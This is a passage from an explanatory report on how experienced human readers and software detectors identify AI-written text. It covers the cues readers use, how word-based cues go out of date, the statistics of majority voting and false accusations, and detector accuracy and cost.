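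Editing may matter because it forces a person to decide what is wrong with a sentence. An editor who has removed the same flourish from 50 AI drafts will probably recognise it in the next one. This would fit the panel and explain why the ordinary readers who wrote or edited did badly, since they had hardly worked on AI text. It doesn't explain why six of the ten recruits, who had all edited AI text, failed to qualify.

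Feedback has the best experimental support, but results are mixed. Milička and colleagues found a difference of almost ten percentage points after fewer than 20 pairs. They also cite an earlier study by Jakesch, Hancock and Naaman, in which immediate feedback on self-descriptions, such as dating profiles, brought no improvement. Instructions appear to help less. *DEDICAITE*, a German project on AI texts in teaching, compared readers with and without special guidance. The two groups' scores, 66% and 63.8%, did not differ significantly, although scholars from outside the humanities improved from 59% to 75%.

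In *Can Humans Tell?* (2026), 1,054 participants could not tell human-written from AI-generated news overall, but accuracy rose over the first 15 to 20 judgements before fatigue set in. The average participant made only about two judgements, so this pattern describes the few who made many more.

Some of the skill may be talent that predates any use of LLMs. Chein, Martinez and Barone found that people with higher fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems, were better at identifying AI text, while time spent online made no difference. Wang and colleagues think that strong command of the language and analytical ability probably help too. Talent would explain why some recruits failed despite having the right background. It could also make experience seem to matter more than it does, because people with a talent for judging prose may be more likely to become editors.

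The 300-article study can't separate these explanations, because its panel had exposure, relevant work and ability proven by the entrance test. To separate them in a randomised experiment, researchers would recruit people who rarely use LLMs, without screening them, and measure their starting ability by having them judge a batch of full-length articles. Each person would then spend several weeks on one randomly assigned activity: reading articles labelled as AI-written, editing AI drafts, judging articles and learning the answers, or editing human drafts. Finally, everyone would judge a new batch, written by a model that nobody had practised on.

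If the people who edited AI drafts improved more than those who only read AI articles, editing would explain the difference. If people's first scores mostly predicted their second, whatever they had done in between, talent would be the better explanation. With about 32 people in each group, the researchers would have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 10% to 40% in the share who score at least 54 out of 60. At the $2 per article that Russell and colleagues paid, the two rounds of testing would cost about $31,000, not including the training.

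A cheaper first step would be to give one batch to 32 editors who work with LLMs and 32 who don't, and to publish every editor's score. This would cost under $8,000 and provide the comparison that the 300-article study lacks, but it could not rule out that more talented editors had chosen to work with LLMs.

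## What experienced readers notice in the text

Russell and colleagues collected 1,500 explanations from their five experienced readers. These show what the readers took as signs of AI writing and which of their beliefs misled them, but they don't establish where the skill comes from.

### The cues in 1,500 explanations

To count the reasons, the researchers sorted them into 14 categories plus "other". Two of the researchers separately labelled a sample of 25 explanations, one from each reader for each batch, then agreed on the labels and refined the categories. They wrote instructions for GPT-4o, and once its labels matched theirs on most of the sample, they had it label all 1,500 explanations, which cost about $6. GPT-4o could assign several categories to one explanation and had to quote the words that justified each one.

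Agreement on "most" of 25 explanations is a weak standard, and the researchers give no agreement rate for the rest. The order of the top few cues is probably right, but differences of one or two percentage points between cues mean little.

The examples in the table are invented lines from an imaginary article about an island ferry.

| Cue | Share of explanations | What readers associated with AI | Invented example |
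|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 53.1% | Particular words that models overuse | "The ferry is a testament to this vibrant community." |
| Sentence structure | 35.9% | Repeated patterns, such as "not only ... but also" and lists of three | "It carries not only passengers but also mail, medicine and memories." |
| Grammar and punctuation | 24.8% | Flawless sentences without dashes or ellipses | "When the weather is poor, the ferry remains in the harbor." |
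| Originality | 23.7% | Safe ideas, no surprises or humour | "The ferry is a bridge between two worlds." |
| Quotations | 22.3% | Speakers who sound formal and all alike | "This service plays an essential role in our local economy," said a passenger. |
| Clarity | 19.5% | Over-explaining and irrelevant detail | "The ferry, a boat that carries people over water, lets residents cross the water." |
| Formatting | 15.0% | Capitalised headings, bold lists, paragraphs of equal length | "Reliable Service: The ferry runs twice a day." |
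| Conclusions | 13.1% | Tidy, optimistic summaries | "As the ferry sails on, so do the hopes of the island." |
| Formality | 12.3% | No contractions, slang or filler words | "The captain does not anticipate that the vessel will retire." |
| Names and titles | 11.7% | The same few names, all with the same title | "Dr. Emily Thompson, a ferry expert, agrees." |
| Tone | 9.3% | Steadily neutral or positive | "Every crossing is an inspiring reminder of what neighbors can do." |
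| Introductions | 7.3% | Generic openings or scenery without background | "On a misty October morning, a small boat leaves the harbor." |
| Factuality | 7.2% | Errors and inventions | "The ferry crosses the 300-mile strait in 20 minutes." |
| Topics | 3.1% | Avoidance of dark subjects | "The sinking of 1911 brought the islanders closer together." |

The percentages include explanations for both correct and incorrect verdicts, whether the reader judged the article human or AI-written. For example, a reader who took "chunky" and "musky" as signs of a human food writer was counted as mentioning vocabulary. On average, readers mentioned between two and three kinds of cue per explanation.

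A reader with a word list could find some of these cues quickly, but others depend on judgement. One reader noticed o1-Pro's attempt at wit in describing penguins that "stand on their own flippers". Another objected that every expert in a GPT-4o article sounded like the others and like the surrounding text. A third, who knew about figure skating, saw that an article had wrongly given "quad axel" as another name for the backflip.

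The reasons readers give may not be what led them to their verdicts. A reader can sense that a text is AI-written and only then look for a phrase to justify it, and this task required a justification every time. One reader said that an article felt slightly artificial but that they could not find a clear clue.

Readers also sometimes gave doubtful reasons for correct answers. One correctly said that a human had written an article, arguing that AI would not have used the verb "bolstering". But Wikipedia's guide to signs of AI writing, which volunteer editors compile from AI text found on the site, lists "bolstered" as a word that ChatGPT overused from 2023 to mid-2025.

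To find out which cues affect readers' verdicts, researchers would have to change one cue and leave the rest of the article alone. They could replace the name Dr. Emily Thompson with a less common one and see whether the verdicts changed. Russell and colleagues did not try this. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this kind on AI models that judged texts and gave reasons. Claude Opus 5.5 sometimes argued that a person must have written a text because it contained a date from before LLMs existed. But when the researchers changed every year to 2026 in 190 dated documents, at most four of its verdicts on who wrote the prose changed, no more than when they asked again about the unchanged documents. The cues people cite may likewise have little effect on their verdicts.

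### How the same cues mislead ordinary readers

The four ordinary readers in the pilot study noticed some of the same features but misinterpreted them. They treated any "fancy" or uncommon word as a sign of AI. The experienced readers knew which particular words models overuse, and most of those aren't rare. The researchers compiled a list of about 130 such words and phrases from the experienced readers' notes, including "crucial", "key", "role" and "community".

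Grammar misled the ordinary readers too. They expected people to write more correctly than machines, so they attributed errors to machines. The experienced readers knew that models rarely make grammatical errors and that people often do, even in edited magazines. The online workers tested by Clark, August and colleagues had similarly disagreed about whether spelling mistakes suggested a person or a machine.

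The ordinary readers also attributed neutral writing to AI, which led to many false accusations because news reports are meant to be neutral. Experienced readers also mentioned flat or steadily cheerful prose, but in fewer than one in ten explanations.

These beliefs help explain why the ordinary readers called about half of the human articles AI-written. A professional news article often has an unusual word, a neutral tone and a small mistake.

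Giving ordinary readers the experienced readers' word list might not help much. The list also contains common terms like "life", "health", "change" and "such as", so a reader who used it as a checklist could accuse nearly anyone of using AI. Wikipedia's guide warns that one or two AI words in an edit may be a coincidence, but that a large number is among the strongest signs of AI use. The Decoder's *Here's how to spot AI writing, according to Wikipedia editors* also reports that the guide tells editors to look for a combination of signs. Experienced readers presumably have some sense, which a list can't supply, of how often a word like "crucial" normally appears in 700 words.

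### Different readers, different cues

Each of the five experienced readers had favourite cues. Only Annotator 1 noticed that models reuse the same names for the experts they invent. The name Emily or Sarah appeared in 63.3% of GPT-4o's articles and 70% of Claude's. Searching for those two names alone would have caught more of GPT-4o's articles than the ordinary readers did (56.7%), but it would also have flagged any journalist's article that quoted a real Emily or Sarah, and the researchers do not report how many did.

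Annotators 2 and 3 concentrated on language, looking for prose that always followed the rules of writing and for the habit of listing examples in threes. Annotator 4 considered how an article flowed, how specific its details were and why anyone would have written it. Annotator 5 often asked whether the quotations sounded like speech.

Annotators 4 and 5 had the best scores on the batches after the entrance test, and Annotators 2 and 3 had the worst. Judging a text by its reporting and quotations may therefore be safer than judging it by its wording, particularly when the model is new to the reader. With only five readers, though, the difference could just as well come from the readers' ability as from the cues they used.

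Annotator 3's performance collapsed on the o1-Pro batch, which shows how a cue that once worked can mislead a reader. None of Annotator 3's explanations for the Claude or paraphrased batches mentioned formality, but two-thirds of those for the o1-Pro batch did. o1-Pro used contractions, slang and casual words such as "just" and "actually", and Annotator 3 took them as proof of a human writer.

Readers could reasonably take contractions as a sign of a human author, because the AI text they knew tended to avoid them. But models had always been able to write "isn't", and a sign of human authorship is useful only until some model starts to produce it. Signs that are easy to imitate will fail first. A model can add contractions to any article, but it can't easily supply an odd detail that a reporter learned by visiting the place.

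The other readers also wrote more about human-sounding features when they judged o1-Pro's text. Several pointed out that journalists repeat "says" where AI tends to use "notes" or "explains". But Russell and colleagues single out Annotator 3 for prioritizing signs of human writing over signs of AI.

### The article that the majority missed

The panel misjudged only one article, which o1-Pro generated about the Rubin Observatory and a possible ninth planet, "Planet X". The three readers who relied most on vocabulary and sentence structure failed to identify it as AI-written.

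The article does lack many of the cues in the table. It contains no "delve", "tapestry", "testament" or "crucial". It uses contractions throughout, and one astronomer calls the observatory "really a game-changer". None of the four scientists it names is called Emily or Sarah. All four are real, and two of them, Konstantin Batygin and Mike Brown, did propose the planet in 2016. The article uses "said" for every speaker, as a newspaper would, rather than "noted" or "explained".

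The article also has the kind of detail that readers associated with human reporting. It correctly gives the width of the observatory's mirror as 8.4 metres and its field of view as about 40 times the size of the full Moon. It even reports doubts about the planet, including the possibility that the evidence is a statistical fluke.

The punctuation would also have misled the readers. The article contains more than ten dashes, and in their explanations the readers treated dashes as a sign of human writing.

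Besides the "This isn't just another telescope" line and the uplifting last sentence, the text still contains several words from the readers' own list, including "quest", "powerful", "underscores" and "valuable". It gives all four scientists the title "Dr." at first mention, which the readers had noticed as an AI habit. All five section headings are capitalised the same way, as in "Why the Search Matters" and "Technological Edge".

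The four quotations, from three astronomers, are the best evidence. Each opens with a short, catchy remark, followed by the speaker's name and then a longer explanation in complete sentences. The model had only a headline and subtitle to work from, so it almost certainly invented the quotations. A reader had good reason to doubt that three different people would all talk this way.

The article also quotes no one who doubts that the planet exists. It mentions "skeptics" and "others" without naming any, although a reporter covering a scientific dispute would normally have phoned at least one. Wikipedia's guide lists such vague attributions among its signs of AI writing. The section on what happens if the observatory finds nothing soon turns to the "valuable lessons" that scientists would learn anyway.

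Annotator 4, who looked at flow, specific detail and the motivation behind an article, identified every o1-Pro article and so must have identified this one. The majority missed it because most of the remaining cues were outside the categories that three of the readers checked first.

### What led experienced readers to accuse human writers

Together, the five readers made 42 false accusations. Vocabulary came up in 13 of the 42 explanations (31%), typically because a journalist had used a word such as "delve" or "crucial". Models learned these words from human writing, and people still use them. Russell and colleagues add that readers who fixate on sentence structure could also accuse a human writer. Journalists list things in threes too, and "not only ... but also" was common long before LLMs.

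Readers mentioned vocabulary in 53.1% of all their explanations but in only 31% of those where they wrongly called an article AI-written, so these figures don't show that vocabulary is an especially dangerous cue. Deciding how far to trust it would require knowing how often readers were right when they called an article AI-written because of its vocabulary, which the 31% figure doesn't measure.

Formality was a major source of error on the o1-Pro articles, mostly because of Annotator 3. Readers thus made mistakes by treating an AI-sounding word as proof of AI or a casual one as proof of a human author.

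### Words date quickly

Vocabulary was already becoming a less useful clue during the study. Readers mentioned it in 69.8% of their explanations for correct verdicts on GPT-4o's unedited articles, compared with 57.1% for o1-Pro's.

As of June 2026, Wikipedia's guide listed 19 words typical of AI text from 2023 to mid-2024, when GPT-4 was ChatGPT's leading model. It listed 12 for the GPT-4o period, up to mid-2025, and only four for the GPT-5 period after that: "emphasizing", "enhance", "highlighting" and "showcasing". Only "emphasizing" is on all three lists. "Delve", perhaps the most famous AI word, became less frequent late in 2024 and dropped off sharply in 2025.

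These periods are rough, as the editors say. The guide lists "tapestry" only in the first, but Reinhart and colleagues found that GPT-4o still used the word more than 150 times as often as people did. The kind of text probably matters, because there are fewer occasions to use "tapestry" in an encyclopedia article than in a short story. Still, a reader who memorised the list for 2023 would find few of its words in ChatGPT's later prose.

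Punctuation can change even faster. Russell and colleagues' categories, from around the start of 2025, describe AI text as avoiding dashes. By October of that year, the Wikipedia guide listed em dashes as a mark of AI (FlowingData, *Signs of AI writing on Wikipedia*, 2025). In April 2026, *StoryScope* (Russell, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2026), a study of AI fiction, still included em dashes among the things AI overuses but noted that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 used far fewer. Eight months later, the models that Desai and colleagues tested associated Claude with dashes that have a space on either side.

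Invented names have been a less consistent cue, because they can disappear from one company's models and persist in another's. o1-Pro tended to use the names of real people, which removed Annotator 1's best cue within a few months. But when Desai and colleagues generated news articles with late-2026 models, Gemini still gave its invented sources common default names, while GPT models now tended to avoid inventing such details and to point out gaps in the evidence.

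### Habits that may last longer

Many signs in Wikipedia's guide concern how a text treats its subject, regardless of the exact wording. The most distinctive is inflated importance. In one example, the founding of a statistics office in 1989 marks "a pivotal moment". Models often add such claims at the end of a sentence with an "-ing" phrase. The guide shows this construction both in a June 2023 text about an Algerian town, whose location is "further enhancing its significance", and in an August 2025 text about a pancake restaurant, whose press coverage is "underscoring its role" as a late-night venue.

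The guide's editors attribute this to the way LLMs generate statistically likely text, which tends to replace an unusual fact with a statement that would fit many subjects. The inventor of a train-coupling device becomes "a revolutionary titan of industry", which is grander and less informative. If that explanation is right, changing which words a model overuses would not fix the problem. The problem may still become harder to notice, since the editors find that newer models are more subtly positive than GPT-4 was.

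The largest study of such habits is *StoryScope*, which covers 10,272 published short stories by people. Five models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each wrote a version of every story from a summary of its premise. The stories averaged almost 5,000 words. The researchers had one model convert a sample of them into structured notes on elements such as plot, characters and time. That model then compared the notes for the human and AI versions and proposed questions that might separate the two. Another model answered 304 such questions about every story.

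A classifier using only the 257 questions unrelated to style scored 93.2% on a measure that gives human and AI stories equal weight. The score hardly changed after a model rewrote clichés and other stylistic flaws in some of the stories.

| Narrative habit | AI stories | Human stories |
|---|---|---|
| The narrator explains the theme | 77% | 52% |
| Emotion appears as physical sensation, such as a tight chest | 81% | 38% |
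| There are no subplots | 79% | 57% |
| The story refers to specific texts or authors | 24% | 47% |
| The narrator addresses the reader directly | 7% | 28% |

These differences in narrative habits are much smaller than the differences in word use. In an equal mix of human and AI stories, a narrator who explains the theme would raise the chance of AI authorship from 50% to only about 60%. If the story also expressed emotions physically and had no subplots, the chance would be about 81%, assuming the habits were independent, which they probably aren't entirely. In an equal mix of human and GPT-4o passages, the word "tapestry" would have made AI authorship about 99% likely, though an overused word can be such strong evidence for a year or two. Each narrative habit is weak evidence, so a reader needs several of them and enough text to find them in.

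The claim that narrative signs will outlast stylistic ones is still a prediction. *StoryScope* tested five models, all recent at the time, so it did not compare older models with newer ones. People did not judge the stories, and a reader may not notice that subplots are missing. Software trained on the full text did even better, at over 99%, so style still helped distinguish AI fiction from human fiction.

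The measurements depend on an AI model's answers, though people mostly agreed with those answers in a check of 240. *Residual Cross-Model Narrative Convergence under Shared Prompts* (2026), an audit of the method, cautions that features labelled "perspective" do not fully capture what literary scholars mean by a narrator's voice and point of view. It adds that automated measures of diversity may miss distinctions that human readers would notice.

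The best sign that cues in non-fiction last is that models' explanations of their judgments in late 2026 included several cues that the five readers had cited about two years earlier. Desai and colleagues report that Claude's news articles gave quoted speakers polished, memorable lines, and that GPT's opinion pieces used neatly balanced contrasts. Quotations that sound written and sentences built on "not this but that" had persisted through several generations of models. Precise technical detail was still a sign of human ideas. However, these explanations came from software, and nobody has asked a new panel of people to judge late-2026 articles and explain their judgments in the same way.

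### Are the models becoming more alike?

When models share habits, a reader who knows one model's writing can recognise another's, as Annotators 1 and 3 did with Claude's. Several studies suggest that shared habits are common. Research cited in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* found that people who write with an LLM end up with similar styles even when their models come from different companies. In *StoryScope*, the five models' stories formed a cluster, and even the two models that differed most were slightly closer to each other than any of the five was to the human stories. Desai and colleagues also cite a 2026 study by Clark, Martin and Mahowald, which found that leading models share a dense style that people find harder to read.

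Yet models differ in style. Desai and colleagues asked models to name the company behind stories, news articles and opinion pieces by 34 LLMs. Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon correctly attributed 98% of the texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They associated GPT with hedged claims and aphorisms, Claude with dry wit and quiet endings, and Gemini with stacked adjectives and clichés. The best model was right about only 35% of the texts from eight other companies. It often attributed those texts to Claude or GPT, perhaps because some of the eight companies had trained their models on the larger companies' output.

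Both findings can be true, because models may build texts in a similar way and still differ in wording and punctuation. That would fit the results on the Claude batch, where Annotator 2, who relied on ChatGPT's vocabulary, did badly while most of the others did well. Readers who mainly know one company's typical vocabulary should therefore expect more trouble with a new model than readers who look at how the text develops.

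Human writing is changing too. Reuters Institute's *How AI-generated prose diverges from human writing and why it matters* reports that "delve", "intricate", "underscore" and "commendable" are becoming more common in English. Wikipedia's guide cites research that found the influence of LLMs in podcasts and other speech as early as 2024, and says some writers now change their style to avoid accusations. Readers who still use a 2024 word list will probably miss more AI text than before and accuse more people who have picked up the words themselves.

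## Pooled votes, false accusations and software detectors

The five experienced readers looked for different things in the articles, and Russell and colleagues credit this variety for the success of the readers' majority vote. If one reader saw nothing odd in an article's vocabulary, another might notice that its quotations didn't sound like speech.

### How voting removes errors

Suppose three readers each misjudge one article in ten and their mistakes are independent, so that one reader's mistake about an article makes the others no more likely to be wrong about it. A majority vote is wrong only if at least two of them are wrong. The chance that a particular pair is wrong and the third reader is right is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 0.9%. There are three possible pairs, which makes 2.7%, and the chance that all three are wrong adds 0.1%. The vote would therefore be wrong 2.8% of the time, compared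 with 10% for each reader alone. With five such readers, it would be wrong 0.9% of the time.

The five readers in the 300-article study differed in accuracy, so the chance of each combination of errors has to be calculated separately. Annotators 1 to 5 missed 3.3%, 12%, 40.7%, 2.7% and 6.7% of the AI articles. The most likely way for the majority to be wrong was for Annotators 2, 3 and 5 to miss an article that the other two caught, which has a chance of 0.12 × 0.407 × 0.067 × 0.967 × 0.973, or about 0.3%. The 16 combinations in which three or more readers are wrong have a total chance of 0.8%. Over 150 AI articles, the expected number of majority errors is therefore 1.2, and the panel made one.

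For human-written articles, the same calculation gives an expected error rate of 0.1%, or about 0.2 errors in 150 articles, and the panel made none. Independent mistakes by the readers would therefore be enough to explain the panel's near-perfect result.

The overall rates average over large differences between batches, especially for Annotator 3. Repeating the calculation batch by batch still predicts 1.2 missed AI articles, but about 1.1 of them are in the two o1-Pro batches, where Annotator 3 detected almost none of the AI articles.

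Voting can only amplify skill that readers already have. The ordinary readers in the pilot were right about 52% of the time, and a panel of five people like them would be right about 54%.

### When readers share a mistake

If five readers all applied the same word list, their verdicts would not be independent at all. They would be right and wrong about the same articles, so their majority vote would be no better than one reader's verdict and would cost five times as much.

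Real panels fall somewhere in between. Suppose 2% of AI articles contain none of the cues that any of the readers looks for. The majority will miss those articles, and adding more readers with the same habits won't help. This was part of the problem with the article about the Rubin Observatory, which had too few of the verbal cues that three of the five readers relied on.

The close match between prediction and result doesn't prove that the readers' mistakes were independent. One miss in 150 is also compatible with a true miss rate as high as 3.1%, nearly four times the calculated rate, so mistakes could overlap considerably without a test of this size detecting it.

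Russell and colleagues suggest teaching every reader most of the distinguishing features. This would probably improve individual scores, but it could also make the readers' mistakes more alike. Letting them discuss an article before voting carries the same risk.

### What no false accusations in 150 can show

A panel that wrongly accused 2% of human authors would still clear all 150 about one time in 20, since 0.98^150 is about 4.8%. A higher rate would produce a clean record less often, so 2% is roughly the 95% upper bound on the majority's false positive rate. Dividing three by the number of human-written articles gives nearly the same bound for any reasonably long record with no false accusations.

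The bound allows only for luck in which articles came up, not for a different panel or a different kind of writing.

To lower the upper bound on the false accusation rate to 0.5%, the panel would have to judge about 600 human-written articles without a single false accusation. At the study's average pay, that would cost about $8,500 and take each reader about 60 hours. A bound of 0.1% would require about 3,000 articles and $42,000.

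Single readers have weaker records. Even for Annotator 5, who made only two false accusations, the upper bound is about 4.1%.

### How many accusations would be right

Even with a low false positive rate, such as 2%, many accusations can be wrong if few of the texts are AI-written. The panel's five readers averaged a true positive rate of 86.9% and a false positive rate of 5.6%. If a reader with those rates checked 1,000 texts, 50 of them AI-written, they would flag about 43 of the AI texts and 53 of the 950 human ones, so more than half of the accusations would be wrong.

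The table compares this reader with the panel, using the 2% upper bound as the panel's false positive rate.

| Texts judged | Judge | AI texts flagged | Human texts flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 AI, 950 human | Average single reader | 43 | 53 | 45% |
| 50 AI, 950 human | Panel | 50 | 19 | 72% |
| 500 AI, 500 human | Average single reader | 435 | 28 | 94% |
| 500 AI, 500 human | Panel | 497 | 10 | 98% |

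The panel's figures are deliberately pessimistic. If its members made mistakes independently, its false positive rate would be 0.1%. It would then flag about one of the 950 human texts, and 98% of its accusations would be correct. From the study, we can tell only that the true share of correct accusations is between 72% and 100%.

Individual readers also differ widely from the average. In the batch with 50 AI texts, 79% of Annotator 5's accusations would be right, compared with 28% of Annotator 2's. All these figures assume that readers' error rates are the same whether AI texts are rare or make up half the batch, which nobody has tested on this panel.

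The average reader's accusations are wrong more often than right when AI texts make up less than about 6% of the total. Some kinds of writing are now far above that level. Desai and colleagues collected 1,559 recently published journal peer reviews, and Pangram flagged 770 of them, or 49%. It flagged very few of the literary stories and Reddit comments they collected at about the same time. They also cite a study that classed 31.1% of the filtered web text from August 2026 as AI-generated. The same reader's "AI" verdict is therefore more likely to be right about a peer review than about a story in a literary magazine.

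### Software on the same 300 articles

Russell and colleagues also ran their 300 articles through five software detectors. Pangram and GPTZero were trained on examples of human and AI text. The other three are openly available. Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT use language models to measure how predictable a text is, while RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing program. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to judge the articles.

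The table gives true positive rates, with false positive rates in brackets.

| Judge | Three unedited batches | All five batches |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of five readers | 98.9% (0%) | 99.3% (0%) |
| Average single reader | 88.7% (5.6%) | 86.9% (5.6%) |
| Pangram, trained on humanised text | 100% (1.1%) | 99.3% (2.7%) |
| Pangram, standard version | 100% (1.1%) | 98.0% (2.0%) |
| GPTZero | 91.1% (0%) | 85.3% (0.7%) |
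| Fast-DetectGPT | 94.4% (1.1%) | 80.0% (7.2%) |
| Binoculars, higher-accuracy setting | 88.9% (0%) | 66.7% (1.3%) |
| RADAR | 22.2% (1.1%) | 15.3% (2.0%) |
| GPT-4o with the readers' guide | 95.6% (10.0%) | 78.0% (10.7%) |

The last column uses the totals Russell and colleagues printed, some of which don't match their results for the separate batches. The batch results average 84.0% for GPTZero and 72.7%, with 2.0% false positives, for Fast-DetectGPT.

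Pangram was the only detector that matched the panel. Its humanised-text version caught the same number of AI articles, 149, but wrongly flagged four human ones, while the panel flagged none. This difference is too small to show that the panel was less prone to false accusations, because a split of four to none in either direction would occur about one time in eight if the two were equally prone to them. Both versions of Pangram were clearly better than the average single reader.

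The other detectors, except RADAR, did reasonably well on unedited text but much worse on the disguised articles. Fast-DetectGPT and RADAR were also at a disadvantage because they came without a recommended threshold, and the researchers set one using only 40 other human-written articles.

A written guide to the readers' clues did not enable two language models to weigh those clues as the readers did. Russell and colleagues gave GPT-4o their guide along with each article, and asked for a verdict with reasons. Without the guide or a request for reasons, GPT-4o caught 71.3% of the AI articles and wrongly flagged 6.7% of the human ones. With both, it caught 78% but wrongly flagged 10.7%, almost twice the average reader's rate. OpenAI's o1, given the guide and asked only for a verdict, wrongly flagged none of the human articles but caught only four of o1-Pro's 30 unedited articles.

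### Setting a limit on false accusations

Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, propose that institutions choose a detector by first setting a policy cap, the highest false positive rate they will tolerate. The best detector is then the one that misses the least AI text while staying within the cap. Researchers often test detectors in a similar way, by fixing the false positive rate first.

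The test used 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including news, novels, résumés and reviews, and matching passages by four AI models. With false accusations capped at 0.5%, Pangram missed between 0.1% and 0.35% of the AI passages, depending on the model that wrote them. Originality.ai, another commercial detector, missed 0.8% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's passages and 23% of Claude Opus 4's.

GPTZero missed every AI passage at that cap, although it had done well at its usual settings. Its scores were extreme, and about 0.7% of human passages scored above the threshold whether it was set at 0.1 or 0.9. A threshold high enough to avoid flagging those passages also failed to flag any AI passages. When Jabarian and Imas relaxed the cap to 1%, GPTZero missed only between 0.2% and 2.9% of AI passages. A small change in the rate of false accusations an institution tolerates can therefore change which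 detector it chooses.

Their strictest cap on false accusations, 0.01%, is too low for their data to measure, because it equals a fifth of one passage. At that cap, Pangram still wrongly flagged one passage (0.05%).

Nobody can adjust a reader's threshold that precisely, but a panel can change how many votes it needs to make an accusation. The figures below come from the five readers' overall rates and again assume that they make mistakes independently.

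| Votes needed to call a text AI-written | AI articles caught | Human articles wrongly accused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 25.3% |
| 2 of 5 | Over 99.9% | 2.5% |
| 3 of 5 | 99.2% | 0.1% |
| 4 of 5 | 89.6% | 0.002% |
| 5 of 5 | 45.9% | Under 0.001% |

The tiny percentages at the bottom aren't credible as they stand, because even a slight overlap in the readers' mistakes would raise them many times over. The general pattern is more reliable. An editor choosing which submissions to read again could act on two votes. A university considering a misconduct charge might want four, but would then miss about a tenth of the AI texts. Requiring all five votes would let Annotator 3 block most of the accusations against o1-Pro's articles.

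Annotator 3 was still useful to the panel. Annotators 1, 4 and 5, voting without the other two, would have missed only about 0.5% of AI articles, slightly fewer than all five together. But they would have wrongly accused about 0.6% of human authors, five times the full panel's rate. Annotator 3 rarely accused anyone, which made it harder for the others to form a majority against an innocent author.

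Jabarian and Imas expect detectors, AI models and humanising tools to keep changing in response to one another. They recommend regular public audits, similar to bank stress tests, so that institutions can reset their thresholds.

### Software at the end of 2026

The software results on the 300 articles are now largely outdated. In December 2026 Desai and colleagues reported how language models judged 36,427 documents from 24 public collections, including news, student essays, fiction and peer reviews. The documents averaged 751 words, about as long as the articles in the earlier study. Each model saw one document at a time, without web access or other tools.

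Google's Gemini 4 Carbon recognised 97.3% of the fully AI-written documents, and Pangram 4.1 recognised 96.7%. Among 9,687 human-written English documents, Gemini wrongly flagged one and Pangram none. The calculation that gave an upper bound of 2% for the panel's rate of false accusations gives about 0.03% for Pangram and about 0.05% for Gemini. The evidence that false accusations are rare is therefore far stronger for the programs than for the panel, though the panel's true rate may be no higher.

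General-purpose models have become much better at recognizing AI-written text since 2024. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, which included AI rewrites of human drafts, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o correctly judged who had written the prose 55% of the time, compared with 94% for Claude Fable 5.2.

Some conditions of the test favoured the software. Desai and colleagues removed about 2,000 human documents from the false-positive count, mostly because machine translation might have affected them. A teacher or editor can't filter incoming texts this way. The collections were public, so some documents may have been in the models' training data. This probably made little difference, because accuracy on 200 newer stories was at most 3.4 points lower than on the older fiction. One of the researchers works for Pangram Labs, which gave the project free use of its detector.

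Gemini's false positive rate may be higher on new writing. It flagged about four (0.5%) of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had labelled human. These could be false accusations or AI articles that Pangram missed. If 0.5% were the true rate, then in a set of 1,000 texts, 50 of them AI-written, Gemini would flag about 49 AI texts and 5 human ones, and 91% of its accusations would be right.

Text of mixed origin was harder to classify. When a model had written, rewritten or polished prose based on a person's ideas, Gemini labelled it as AI in 81.3% of cases. Some of these documents were human drafts with only a few words changed, so a careful reader might reasonably have called them human.

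Published error rates for detectors also depend on how researchers treat uncertain answers. Pangram and GPTZero sometimes answer "Mixed", but in a 2026 test the research group Epoch AI counted only a clear "AI" verdict as a flag. Desai and colleagues instead counted a text as AI-written if the detector put the AI share at half or more. The same detector therefore appears to flag fewer texts under Epoch AI's method.

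### What a panel costs

Each verdict in the study cost $2.82 on average, so five verdicts on one article cost $14.10. For 1,000 articles, the panel would cost $14,100 and each reader would need around 100 hours. Desai and colleagues put the cost of checking 1,000 documents of similar length at $376 for Pangram 4.1 and $27 for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored about as well as Gemini 4 Carbon.

The Pangram fees that Jabarian and Imas listed in 2025 come to about five cents per 1,000 words, but Desai and colleagues give a standard price of five cents per 100 words. Even at the higher price, Pangram costs much less than one reader.

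Jabarian and Imas divide a detector's fee by the share of AI texts it catches to get a cost per detection. This leaves out the cost of checking human texts, which is most of the expense when AI texts are rare. If 50 of 1,000 texts are AI-written, the panel costs about $284 for each AI text it finds, and Pangram 4.1 costs about $8.

Speed also matters, as the readers had a week to judge each batch of 60 articles. Finding four qualified readers took additional work, because ten recruits first had to judge about 325 articles between them. That would cost about $650 at the basic rate of $2 an article. According to The Scientist, institutions that need consistent judgements on a large scale turn to software because such readers are rare and their individual verdicts can be inconsistent.

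For a single disputed text, though, $14 is negligible compared with the cost of a misconduct hearing. An institution that already has a panel could screen everything with software and send only the flagged texts to the readers. In the example with 50 AI texts, Gemini would flag about 54 texts at its less favourable error rate, and having the panel judge them would cost about $760.

This only protects innocent authors if the readers and the software make different mistakes. Both might wrongly flag an article by a journalist who likes the word "crucial". Russell and colleagues do not report whether individual readers also misjudged the human articles that Pangram flagged. The readers shouldn't know the software's results. Around nine in ten of the texts they received would be AI-written, and a reader who knew that could score well by labelling every text AI-written. Mixing in texts that the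 software had cleared would make the readers' verdicts more informative.

### Reasons as well as verdicts

Members of a human panel could also explain their judgments, which was a clear advantage in 2025, when most detectors gave only a score or a label. *Show, Don't TELL* (Creo and Ranganath, 2026) describes a hypothetical professor who accuses a student because a detector returned "95% AI", then can't explain the number at the hearing.

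Their own detector, TELL, marks passages and gives a reason for each. They fine-tuned an open model from OpenAI on about 2,300 annotated examples, 316 of which drew on comments from Russell and colleagues' readers, then trained it further by rewarding correct verdicts. In one example, TELL marked a passage that contradicted itself about which machine in a file-sharing system was the server. A person can check a reason like that without knowing anything about detection.

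TELL's verdicts are much less reliable than the best software's. It caught 63.8% of the AI texts in a varied test set, at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human texts. Creo and Ranganath intend it to support a person's judgement, and they suggest its explanations could also teach people what to look for.

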